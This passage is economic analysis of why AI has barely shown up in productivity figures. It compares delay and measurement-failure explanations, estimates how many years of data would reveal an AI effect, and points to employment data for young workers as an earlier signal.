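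Delay fits the evidence better, because adoption is still shallow and the largest losses occur at stages that companies have barely reorganised. It would also fit the J-curve that followed earlier technologies. But the explanation will be convincing only if firms that adopted AI early and changed how they work pull ahead of similar firms that didn't. McKinsey's respondents who report large profits from AI are more likely to have redesigned their work, but good management might explain both the profits and the redesign.

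Measurement failure probably explains some of the gap between what AI produces and what GDP records, but it doesn't explain why 89% of executives saw no effect on productivity in their own firms, since they could notice one without national statistics.

The next productivity figures will distinguish these explanations only if AI's effect is large. A single quarter's figure is weak evidence, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4% and later revised it to 2.1%. If annual growth normally varies by about one percentage point around its average, the average of n years has a typical error of 1/√n points. An AI effect of half a point a year would then take 16 years to reach twice that error, while an effect of two points would take one year.

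Employment data may provide an answer sooner for young workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* updates the payroll results, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues plan monthly updates. If the gap keeps widening while hiring recovers in occupations less exposed to AI, a general hiring slump will be a much less plausible explanation.
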